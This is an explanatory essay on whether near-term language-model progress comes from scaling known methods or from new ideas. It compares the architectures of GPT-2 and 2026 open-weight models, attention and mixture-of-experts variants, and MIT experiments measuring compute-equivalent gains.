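# Do known next steps or new ideas drive near-term AI progress?

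## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Large language models are neural networks that learn from large collections of text and then produce text, computer code and answers to questions. They became familiar to the public when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and their abilities have grown quickly since. Governments drafting rules and companies planning data centres need to estimate what these systems will do in one to three years. Many forecasts are based on the assumption that developers build current models in similar ways and improve them through steps that a well-informed outsider could have named in advance. The opposing view is that progress depends on new ideas, and that nobody can predict when those will come.

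The assumption contains three statements:

1. Current models share most of their design.
2. Recent gains came from extending known methods.
3. Forecasters can therefore predict near-term progress by extending present trends.

Each statement in the list can be true or false on its own, although the "therefore" presents them as a single argument. If one company invents an entirely new training method and its competitors copy it within months, they all still share a design, but the gain came from a new idea. If companies instead pick different published ideas, their designs diverge even though nobody has invented anything.

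The third statement is also less closely tied to the second than it seems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) supports both, treating a decade or more of steady growth in computing power as grounds for extrapolation and attributing the equally steady gains in efficiency mostly to many small changes that add up. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* recommends extrapolating from the current growth of language models even if those models eventually stop improving. It argues that laboratories would then try the alternatives they already have "lying around" and progress would resume from the same point at the same rate. If so, trends could hold even if known methods fail. Progress could also slow while developers stick to known methods, since they might run short of data, energy or money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts,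 lists all three as possible constraints. It also notes that particular abilities can appear abruptly while average performance climbs smoothly. Models became much better at adding large numbers, for instance, once users prompted them to work step by step.

### How developers make a large language model

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units that do arithmetic on them. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight or parameter. Developers first choose the architecture, which specifies the network's operations, their order and how they connect. They usually start with the transformer, a 2017 architecture that alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers. When the model processes a token (a word or part of one), attention lets it use information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately.

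At this stage the network can do nothing useful because its weights hold arbitrary values. Developers collect text, filter out duplicates and poor material, and start pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, a rule called the optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions.

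Later stages, together called post-training, shape that base model. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers reached after long written reasoning. Developers then connect the model to other software, such as web search, content filters or programs that let it act over many steps.

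A trained model uses computation every time it answers, and it can use more by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by producing several attempts and choosing among them. The extra computation can improve the answers while the weights stay the same, so a developer may raise performance without retraining the model.

Instella-MoE, a fairly small model built entirely on AMD chips, shows how the stages of training compare in size. Its makers released the weights from every major stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 27 layers and 16 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.8 billion for any one token. Pretraining used 7.1 trillion tokens, in sequences of about 4,000. A "mid-training" stage then used about 100 billion tokens chosen for science and reasoning, little more than one per cent of the pretraining amount. Next, the team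 extended the length of text the model can handle to about 64,000 tokens. The remaining stages were, in order, fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, reinforcement learning on following instructions, and learning from several teacher models. Training kept changing the weights, but the network had the same 27 layers throughout.

### Where architecture ends and training method begins

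A simple test separates architecture from training method in most cases. If you wiped the weights from a finished model, the wiring that remained would be its architecture. Training method is whatever gave the weights their values, including the data, objective, optimizer, schedule and reinforcement learning. Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to language-model designs, makes the same distinction. He counts the choice between ordinary feed-forward layers and a mixture of experts as a real difference in architecture, while labels such as "base", "instruct" and "reasoning" usually describe training or intended use. Two models with different labels and very different behaviour can therefore have the same architecture.

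The optimizer is not part of the untrained network's wiring, so it belongs to training method. Much of the literature nevertheless groups it with architecture. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses "algorithm" for changes to either the architecture or the training recipe, including the optimizer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, prefers "software progress", which also includes better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats data and algorithms as separate drivers. Anyone comparing two estimates of "algorithmic progress" first has to check what each one includes.

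A mixture of experts also involves both architecture and training method. This design splits a feed-forward layer into many parts, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. In Instella-MoE, each token goes to 6 of 64 experts, plus 2 that process every token. The experts and the router are architecture. But a router can send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others, so Liu and colleagues add an adjustable bonus to each expert's score and change it between training steps to even out the load. They also add a small penalty for imbalance to the training objective. These balancing rules are part of the training method, even though they would have no purpose in a model without experts.

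The number of parameters is harder to classify, because sources disagree about it. Liu and colleagues list it among their architecture settings, whereas Raschka groups it with training data and optimization as factors that matter besides architecture. Treating it as scale is clearer, because a developer can widen every layer of a transformer and multiply its parameters while keeping the same operations in the same order. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI did much the same with GPT-3, its 2020 model, when it trained one design at a range of sizes. This let OpenAI observe the effect of size by itself.

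Some parts of a model exist only during training. In its first two training stages, Instella-MoE had an extra module that predicted one further token ahead, which gave the model a richer signal to learn from. The team then switched the module off, so the model doesn't use it when answering. Under the blank-wiring test, the module counts as training method because it would appear in a diagram of the network during pretraining but not in one of the finished model.

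### Three grades of step

Improvements also differ in how far they depart from current practice. The smallest departure is scaling, which means doing more of what developers already do, with more chips, more text or a longer run of reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has recently grown about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models.

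Adoption means taking up a published idea that nobody has shown to work in a large model. Many ideas stay unproven for years because a proper trial takes so much computation. In *ArchSpace* (2026), the search for good training settings for one design, over two stages of training, used about 1.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, more than ten times as many as a single run with the chosen settings. Small trials are a poor substitute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on how many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

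Invention, finally, uses an idea that nobody has published.

Scaling plainly counts as a known next step and invention as a new idea, but adoption can count as either, as mixture of experts shows. Türkoğlu dates the modern form of the method to a 2017 paper that tested it on language modelling and translation. In 2022, Switch Transformers developed the method for transformers and simplified the router so that it picked a single expert for each input. Leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, now use the design widely. A forecaster writing in 2018 could have named mixture of experts as a candidate because the paper was public, so its later success can count as a known step. But she had no demonstration that it would work in the large transformers of the 2020s, and it was one of a great many proposals in the literature, most of which failed. She might reasonably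 have left it out of a forecast of what would improve models by 2026, so its success can also count as a new idea.

The choice determines how much the second statement of the claim asserts. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* applies the generous reading broadly. It traces the pretraining objective to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and the reinforcement learning used in post-training to methods from 1992, and concludes that the major breakthroughs were arguably new applications of old ideas. If such distant precursors count, almost any advance qualifies as known and the statement can hardly be false. If adopting an old idea counts as novelty, the statement is much harder to support, because only scaling would be evidence for it. Epoch AI gives a reason to take this stricter reading seriously, which is that training on human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been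 wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019. Even if someone had these ideas early, only larger models could show whether they worked.

A workable convention is to call a step known if it extends a technique already published or in use when the forecaster writes, and novel if the technique was neither. This counts adoption of existing techniques as known, a choice that strongly affects the answer. The label also depends on the forecast's date, since every novel idea becomes known soon after publication. A technique used secretly at one company is hard to classify, because that company's staff can include it in a forecast and outsiders cannot.

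### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare a better optimizer with cleaner data or a new kind of attention, researchers need a common unit, usually the compute-equivalent gain. A new method that reaches the same performance as before with a quarter of the training compute has a gain of 4.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures the gain from an improvement in terms of compute. It compares the performance of two models with the same training compute, C, one trained the old way and one with the improvement added. It then estimates C′, the compute the old way would need to match the improved model. The gain is C′/C. Epoch AI explains the related idea of effective compute, which is the gain multiplied by the compute actually used. A developer with 100 units of compute and a gain of 4 gets results that would previously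 have required 400 units.

The number applies to a particular test. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be worth five times the compute overall, because learning to use a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training tends to help with nearly everything. The number also leaves out resources used outside training, such as the compute needed to produce answers. One technique in their survey uses a second model to rate 100 candidate solutions and submit the best. Its gain exceeded 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. The gain may also change with the size of the training run, so Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. One figure describes the improvement at every size only if f is constant. Otherwise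 the gain is scale-dependent, and a figure means little without the amount of compute at which it was measured.

### Why the size of the steps matters to forecasters

Suppose that efficiency improves fourfold a year on average. If the improvement comes from fifteen separate advances a year, each multiplying efficiency by 1.1, efficiency still rises about 2.6-fold in a year when five of them fail to appear, and the past rate is a fair guide to the next few years. The same average could come from a single 64-fold advance about once every three years. Most years would then bring no improvement, and a three-year forecast based on the past rate might be wrong by a factor of 64 in either direction. Gundlach and colleagues ask whether progress follows smooth trends or long quiet periods broken by jumps, and they expect the answer to affect how well anyone can predict future gains.

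Forecasters who expect large steps can still estimate their timing, though only roughly. Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted n years has an even chance of lasting another n. The chance that it lasts at least t more years is n/(n + t). The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a one-in-four chance that an equally important successor arrives within three years and a one-in-four chance that it takes more than 27.

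## What published model designs share and where they differ

Developers of open-weight models publish a configuration file along with the weights, so anyone can check whether the models share most of their design. The file lists the number of layers, the type of attention and the number of experts. Whether the designs are mostly the same depends on which parts one compares, and the easiest way to see the parts is to follow one token through a simple example.

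### One token's path through a model

Nanbeige 4.3 is a coding model with 33 billion parameters, released in October 2026. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's collection of fact sheets on published models, describes it as a stack of 52 layers in the style of Llama, Meta's open-weight family. The model has a vocabulary of 166,912 tokens and a table with one row for each. Each row is a list of numbers, or vector, called the token's embedding. The model looks up the embedding of each incoming token, and the layers then revise it in turn.

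Each layer begins by rescaling a copy of the vector. Llama-style models use RMSNorm, which divides each number in the vector by the root mean square of all of them, then multiplies it by a learned factor. This stops the numbers from growing or shrinking out of range over dozens of layers. The 2017 transformer rescaled after each step, whereas GPT-2 and most later models rescale before it. Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, cites a 2020 finding that rescaling first makes early training more stable.

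In the next step, attention, the model uses the rescaled vector to compute a query, which represents the information to look for, and a key and a value, which later tokens can use. It multiplies the query q by the key kᵢ of each earlier token i, number by number, and adds up the products to get q·kᵢ. An operation called softmax then gives each token i a weight proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where d is the number of entries in the query, and makes the weights sum to one. The model averages the values using these weights. Each layer of Nanbeige 4.3 does this in 56 parallel units called heads.

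That comparison doesn't depend on word order, so the model has to add information about order separately. Rotary position encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the product of a query and a key only through the difference between their angles, which depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

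The model adds the result of attention to the original vector instead of replacing the vector. This addition, called the residual connection, leaves a direct path from the embedding to the output. After another rescaling, the vector goes through the feed-forward layer, which is gated in Llama-style models. The gated layer computes two longer lists from the vector, passes one through a smooth curve, multiplies the two lists together and shrinks the product to the original length. The model adds this result to the vector too, and the next layer repeats these steps. After layer 52, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token according to the scores and feeds it back in as the next input.

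### GPT-2 beside four models of 2026

The table compares GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, with four open-weight models: Nanbeige 4.3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Reflection Beam, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. "Active" parameters are those the model uses for any one token. The last row gives the attention memory each token adds, in KiB (units of 1,024 bytes).

| Component | GPT-2 XL (2019) | Nanbeige 4.3 (October 2026) | Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | Reflection Beam (October 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
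|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 33 billion | 27 billion | 501 billion, 23 billion active | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active |
| Layers | 48 | 52 | 64 | 52 | 93 |
| Position information | A learned vector for each position | Rotation | Rotation of part of each head | Rotation in local layers, none in global layers | None |
| Attention | Multi-head | Grouped-query | 48 recurrent layers, 16 grouped-query | 43 sliding-window layers, 9 global | 69 recurrent layers, 24 latent |
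| Residual connection | Addition | Addition | Addition | Addition, scaled by depth | Weighted links to earlier blocks of layers |
| Feed-forward layer | One network | One gated network | One network | 8 of 256 experts in most layers | 16 of 896 experts, plus 2 shared, in all but one layer |
| Longest text, in tokens | about 1,000 | 524,288 | 262,144 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Memory per token | 300 KiB | 208 KiB | 64 KiB | 208 KiB | 27 KiB |

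GPT-2's components come from a comparison by Raschka, and the later models' components come from his gallery. The sizes for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, come from an outside summary that, like his gallery, is titled *LLM Architecture Gallery*. The summary's memory figure matches what we get by multiplying 48 layers by 3,200 numbers per layer and 2 bytes per number.

All five models turn each token into a vector, alternate between moving information across tokens and processing each token separately, carry earlier results forward through residual connections, and end by scoring candidates for the next token. The components that perform these steps have changed. GPT-2 learned a separate vector for each position, so it had none for positions beyond its limit. Kimi K3 adds no position information, although its recurrent layers still process the tokens in order. Raschka, in *Kimi K3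 Architecture Notes*, knows of no earlier model near the frontier that omitted it from every layer.

The residual connection stayed the same for years but now varies between models too. Kimi K3 divides its layers into eight blocks and uses attention scores to weight each earlier block's contribution. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, instead carry several parallel vectors between layers. GLM-5.3-Flash carries four.

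The memory row overstates how much memory Reflection Beam needs for long texts. Its 208 KiB per token averages 4 KiB for each of its 52 layers, but 43 of those layers discard a token once it is more than 512 tokens back. The 9 global layers keep every token and add about 36 KiB for each one, assuming all layers use the same amount of memory per token.

### The costs behind the attention variants

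Attention needs more computation and memory as the text gets longer. While reading a prompt, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. For 131,072 tokens, that is about 8.6 billion comparisons per head in every layer. While writing, the model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with every token.

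Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens,

where the 2 covers one key and one value. Take a model with 60 layers, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, reading 131,072 tokens. With 64 key-value heads the cache takes about 258 GB. With 8 it takes about 32 GB. This is the memory for one conversation, and a company serving many users at once needs a cache for each.

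In GPT-2's multi-head attention, every query head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set, which reduces the number of key-value heads, for example from 64 to 8. Nanbeige 4.3 has 56 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so seven query heads share each set.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced as multi-head latent attention, compresses the keys and values instead of sharing them. It stores them as one shorter vector and expands that vector when needed, which requires an extra matrix multiplication. Kimi K3's 24 latent layers store 27 KiB per token, or 1.125 KiB each, whereas a grouped-query layer with 8 heads of size 128 stores 4 KiB. At 1.125 KiB per layer, the 60-layer example would need about 9 GB.

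Sliding-window attention limits how far back a token can attend. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 uses five layers with a window of 1,024 tokens for each global layer, and the global layers cover the whole text, so information from further back can still reach a token. In the example with 8 key-value heads, the 10 global layers would need about 5.4 GB, and the 50 local layers would add only 0.2 GB.

Sparse attention can draw on any earlier token but uses only a selection of them. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small component called an indexer rates the earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only the 2,048 rated highest, or one in 64 for a text of 131,072 tokens. The method saves computation but little or no memory, because tokens skipped at one step must stay stored in case the next step needs them. Moonshot showed this in November 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which replaced the 24 latent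 layers of Kimi K3 with sparse versions. Memory per token rose from 27 to 33 KiB, which matches storing one extra 128-number key per layer for the indexer.

Recurrent attention, also called linear attention, doesn't keep a growing store of keys and values. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) trace Kimi K3's version back to a simple change, the removal of the softmax. Without the softmax, the result for a query q is the sum of (q·kᵢ)vᵢ over the earlier tokens. This sum equals Sq, where S is the sum of vᵢkᵢᵀ, a square table of numbers. The model can therefore add each new token's vᵢkᵢᵀ to S and discard its key and value. With a head size of 128, S holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens, however long the text becomes.

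Plain addition soon clutters the table. A refinement called DeltaNet first reads what S already returns for the new key and writes only the correction:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ,

where β sets the strength of the update. Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen3.8, also fades old content before each update. Kimi Delta Attention, the version in Kimi K3, sets the fading in finer detail. State-space layers such as Mamba, which Nvidia uses in its Nemotron models, maintain a fixed-size memory by a different update rule.

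A fixed-size memory can't keep every token separately. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) gives this as the reason Alibaba kept one ordinary attention layer for every three DeltaNet layers in Qwen3-Next. In the 60-layer example, that ratio leaves 15 layers with a growing cache, which need about 8 GB with 8 key-value heads. Developers can also combine the savings. Kimi K3 uses recurrent layers for about three quarters of its depth and latent attention for the rest, so it stores less than a tenth as much per token as GPT-2 XL, which has about one two-thousandth as many parameters.

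### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts reduces computation in the feed-forward layers, which usually contain most of a model's parameters. DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, has 61 layers, most with 256 experts each. In those layers, each token goes to 8 of the 256 experts and to one shared expert, so the model computes with only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. The shared expert can learn common patterns so that the others don't each have to. All 671 billion parameters must still be stored, because the router may pick any expert.

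Developers divide the layer into experts in different ways. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick uses 2 large experts per token and puts them in every other layer, whereas DeepSeek V3 uses 9 experts a quarter as wide and puts them in almost every layer. M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, picks 4 of 128 experts and adds a shared one. Reflection Beam has no shared expert. Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 and, like Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, compresses each token's vector before the chosen experts process it, which reduces the computation each expert needs. All these designs are meant to add parameters faster than computation. The share of parameters active per token is 5.5 per cent in DeepSeek V3, 5.4 in MiniMax M3 and 3.7 in Kimi K3.

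### Alibaba's inventory of attention designs

Tan, Shen and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) made the most systematic comparison of attention across models. Their paper, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, lists 59 releases from 14 model families, dated from 2022 to 22 September 2026. They worked mainly from official papers, model cards and configuration files. Models released together with the same attention design count as one record, and later versions count separately. They call a model hybrid if it uses two or more distinguishable kinds of attention or recurrent memory. They could classify all the records except Kimi k1.5, which was released without a separate description of its attention.

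| Period | Classifiable records | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 (36%) |
| 2026, to 22 September | 27 | 17 (63%) |

Tan and colleagues conclude that attention is diversifying rather than converging on one form. Six of the 17 hybrids they list for 2026 are Qwen models with much the same design, which inflates the count. But the increase remains when we count families instead of releases. Among families with classifiable releases, 5 of 12 included a hybrid in 2024–2025 and 9 of 12 did in 2026. The list also wrongly places MiniMax M2 in May 2026, although its successor, M2.5, came out in February of that year. Moving M2 to 2025 changes little, with hybrids making up 9 of 26 classifiable releases in 2024–2025 and 17 of 26 in 2026.

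The 17 hybrids also differ from one another. Nine combine recurrent layers with some form of attention. Five alternate sliding-window and global layers. The remaining three, two from DeepSeek and one from MiniMax, mix kinds of attention that differ in how they compress or select earlier tokens.

The share of hybrids is an imperfect measure of diversity because it records mixing within models rather than differences between them. If every developer adopted the same mixture, the share would reach 100 per cent even though the designs would be identical. The share can also fall when designs barely change. MiniMax's M3, from June 2026, counts as a hybrid because it has 3 layers of full attention and 57 sparse ones. Its successor, from October 2026, is sparse in all 60 layers and would presumably count as a single type, although 57 layers have the same kind of attention as before.

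Comparing strong models directly gives better evidence of diversity. Tan and colleagues examined eleven leading open-weight models in the 22 September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems. K2-Horizon uses ordinary grouped-query attention in every layer, much like Llama 3 from 2024. GLM-5.3 uses latent attention with sparse selection throughout. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 both have three recurrent layers for each attention layer, but Kimi K3 uses latent attention and the main Qwen3.8 models use grouped-query attention. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, has no recurrent layers and combines 60 sliding-window attention layers with 10 global ones.

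Model size doesn't explain these choices. Alibaba used the same three-to-one pattern for a model of 27 billion parameters and one of 2.4 trillion. But Z.ai released two models with different designs in August 2026. GLM-5.3 has no recurrent layers, while the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 recurrent layers and 11 sparse layers. All eleven models have some way to look up individual earlier tokens, so none relies on recurrent memory alone.

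Developers also reverse direction. In early 2025 MiniMax released a model with seven recurrent layers for each ordinary attention layer, and it used the design again that June. With M2 it returned to grouped-query attention in every layer. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* reports the team's explanation that linear attention seemed to work on regular prompts but had poor accuracy in reasoning and multi-turn conversations. M3 then moved to sparse attention. Soon after MiniMax gave up the recurrent design, Moonshot released its own recurrent hybrid, the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear, and later scaled the approach to 2.8 trillion parameters in Kimi K3. Two capable teams drew opposite conclusions about the same kind of layer at about the same time. Someone forecasting in late 2025 could have listed both options but had little basis for predicting which one each company would choose.

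### How similar is similar?

Raschka, by contrast, found the structures of models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 surprisingly alike, and asked whether developers were "simply polishing the same architectural foundations". He wrote this in 2025, before most of the hybrids in the Alibaba inventory existed, but his later count of designs largely supports this impression. *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts the 138 models in his gallery as of December 2026. Of these, 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, and 36 use latent attention. Only one, xLSTM 7B, has no attention layers.

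The same count also shows the variety that Tan and colleagues describe. Of the 138 models, 46 combine sliding windows with global layers, and 32 use some kind of recurrent layer. The categories overlap, and several entries are retrained copies of other models in the list, so the numbers give only a rough idea of popularity.

The two views are compatible because they describe the models at different levels of detail. In broad outline, practically every published language model, including GPT-2, is a stack of layers that alternately move information between tokens and process each token separately, with residual connections throughout. But the designs of 2026 differ from one another more than those of 2023 did in how they move information between tokens. For example, about three quarters of Kimi K3's layers don't use attention in the 2017 sense for this step.

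Other components have become more alike. Mixture of experts was rare among the open-weight models of 2023, but all of the eleven leading models in the September ranking use it except the small Qwen3.8-27B. The Alibaba inventory covers only attention, so its conclusion about diversification can't be extended to the whole architecture.

Even the attention designs share parts. Between late September and late November 2026, six developers released models with DeepSeek Sparse Attention: a MiMo derivative called Naive-N0.5-Flash, Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash, Tencent's Hy4 and GLM-5.4. But Kimi K3.1 Pro uses it alongside recurrent layers, ERNIE 5.5 Flash uses it in only 6 of 43 layers, and Mistral Large 4 uses it in all 72. Some developers borrow nearly an entire design. Kimi K2 was a scaled-up DeepSeek V3, and the German-English model Soofi S reuses Nvidia's Nemotron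 3 Nano design unchanged, with new training data. Models can therefore combine parts in more varied ways even as they share more of those parts.

Several recent designs also change how the layers are arranged or used. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, splits its 40 layers into an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes. Reading uses 8 billion active parameters per token, and writing uses 16 billion. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice for every token, which gives 106 steps without storing more layers. Inkling 2 Mini, a small model also from September 2026, runs its middle 12 layers three times. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese company Meituan have also added very large lookup tables, so that the model can retrieve frequent patterns instead of computing them. Alibaba's and Meituan's tables are indexed by short runs of tokens, and Meituan's hold about 135 billion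 parameters. Looped layers and lookup tables might become standard, or they might be abandoned, as MiniMax's first hybrid was.

These findings support the first statement with a qualification: published models share a basic plan and, increasingly, mixture of experts, but they differ in how they handle context. Most of the differences concern efficiency. In his notes on Kimi K3, Raschka counts the new residual connections as the only component change not made mainly to save computation or memory. Handling long texts with less computation or memory can still matter a great deal to users, since it lets a model work through a whole code repository or a long series of actions. Controlled experiments are needed to tell whether the variants also make a model more capable for the same training compute.

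### What nobody outside can inspect

The Alibaba group selected its 59 records by hand, without trying to cover every model or weight them by use, and 24 of the 27 records for 2026 come from Chinese developers. Tan and colleagues state that their data describe adoption and can't show that one kind of attention makes a model better, because scores also depend on size, training and the computation spent on each answer.

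Raschka's gallery is broader but also has gaps. His diagrams cover only the part of each model that handles text, and he notes in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* that they leave out many training details.

The larger gap concerns closed models. Raschka notes that OpenAI has not published complete layer specifications for its recent proprietary GPT models. The Alibaba inventory contains no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Outsiders have no full configuration for those systems showing the number of layers, kind of attention, number of experts and total parameter count.

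Open models from the same companies offer only indirect evidence. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma 4 both mix sliding-window and global layers, but a company can build its free models differently from the ones it sells. Some large American companies have disclosed more since September. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open model with 816 billion parameters, 46 sliding-window layers, 16 global layers and 256 experts per layer. Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and a similar mix of local and global attention, has since been added to the gallery. Both fit the established pattern, but extending that pattern to the closed models assumes that similar hardware costs led their developers to similar choices.

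## Experiments that change the architecture and hold the rest fixed

Researchers test whether a design makes a model more capable for the same training compute by training models that differ only in that design. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this for the main changes between 2012 and 2023. They found that most of the total gain came from the move to the transformer, and that refinements to the transformer since 2017 had added little.

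### Undoing the refinements one at a time

The team built a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about one nine-thousandth the size of Nanbeige 4.3, from components that are now standard. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and retuned the learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps). Then they measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

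| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling before each step | Rescaling after each step | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary positions | Fixed wave patterns added to the embeddings | 1.44 |
| Gated feed-forward layer | Ungated layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | The earlier LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

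Plain gradient descent uses one step size for all parameters, while AdamW adapts it to each one. AdamW is the only optimizer change in the table that mattered, since the team found a negligible difference between AdamW and its predecessor, Adam.

No single change doubled efficiency, and the changes together improved it less than their separate results suggest. Multiplying the gains for all the changes except the optimizer predicts that a modern transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as one in the style of 2017. When the team undid all of those changes at once, they found that the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared it with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the main recurrent design before 2017, which reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer is 21.7 times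 as efficient as the LSTM, but the team measured 7.9 times.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a model are adapted to one another. An engine from a century ago might run worse in a modern car than in its original one, so a test that swaps only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Their combined figures also depend on the method of comparison. Fitting curves to models of many sizes gives 1.33 and 7.9, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 and 5.9. By either method, the refinements since 2017 gain less than multiplication predicts.

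Some changes are hard to test in such a small model, so the team took estimates from earlier papers: 2 for mixture of experts, about 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these estimates by 7.9 gives a total of about 76, far below the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated from historical models for roughly the same changes.

### Gains that grow with compute

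The shortfall may arise because some improvements help large models more than small ones. To test this, the team trained modern and 2017-style transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. Even a perfect model could not predict every word of a text, so the team subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9. They fitted the excess loss to a power of the training compute C, measured in arithmetic operations.

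| Design | Fitted excess loss | Extra compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) | About 31,000 times |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) | About 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) | About 1,700 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. For the LSTM, for example, halving the excess takes 2^(1/0.067) times as much compute. The two transformers improve at similar rates, and the LSTM improves much more slowly. The team also trained transformers of many sizes with plain gradient descent, and these improved at about the same rate as those trained with AdamW. AdamW, the better optimizer, therefore seems to save a constant fraction of the compute.

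A difference in exponents makes the gain depend on scale. Let the excess loss be aC^(−α) for the old design and bC^(−β) for the new one, and let f be the gain. By definition, the new design with compute C/f matches the old design with compute C:

b(C/f)^(−β) = aC^(−α).

Solving for f gives

f = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β).

The gain is constant if the exponents are equal, because C drops out, and it grows with compute if β exceeds α. With the fitted values for the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer, the formula becomes roughly f = 0.0008 × C^0.247, so each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about three. The gain is about 7 at 10¹⁶ operations, 13 at 10¹⁷ and 230 at 1.3 × 10²², the compute budget that the team takes as typical of notable models in 2023.

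In this calculation, C is the compute spent on the old design. The team's published figures for 2023 fit a different calculation from the same curves, in which C is the 1.3 × 10²² operations spent on the new design and the gain is how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match it. That gain is (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α−1), or about 1,400. Both numbers are consistent with the fits. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations would match a transformer trained with 6 × 10¹⁹, while a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² would match an LSTM trained with 2 × 10²⁵. A scale-dependent gain therefore needs to be reported with both the amount of compute and the design that uses it.

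### Where the gain by 2023 came from

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM at 2023 compute. Moving from the LSTM to an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data for 3.7, and all the other changes together for 2.6. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the total are shares of its logarithm, which are 72 per cent for the transformer, 16 per cent for the better balance and 12 per cent for the rest.

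The factor of 3.7 comes from a calculation, not a training run. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with the Chinchilla study, which found that parameters and training data should grow at about the same rate. At 2023 compute levels, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give a model 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens under the older rule, but 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens under the newer one. The estimate assumes that developers followed the older rule until the correction appeared, although nobody knows what rule many of them used.

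The factor of 2.6 for other changes includes a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, which the team did not measure itself. That leaves a factor of about 1.3 for gated layers, rotary positions and the other post-2017 changes in the experiments.

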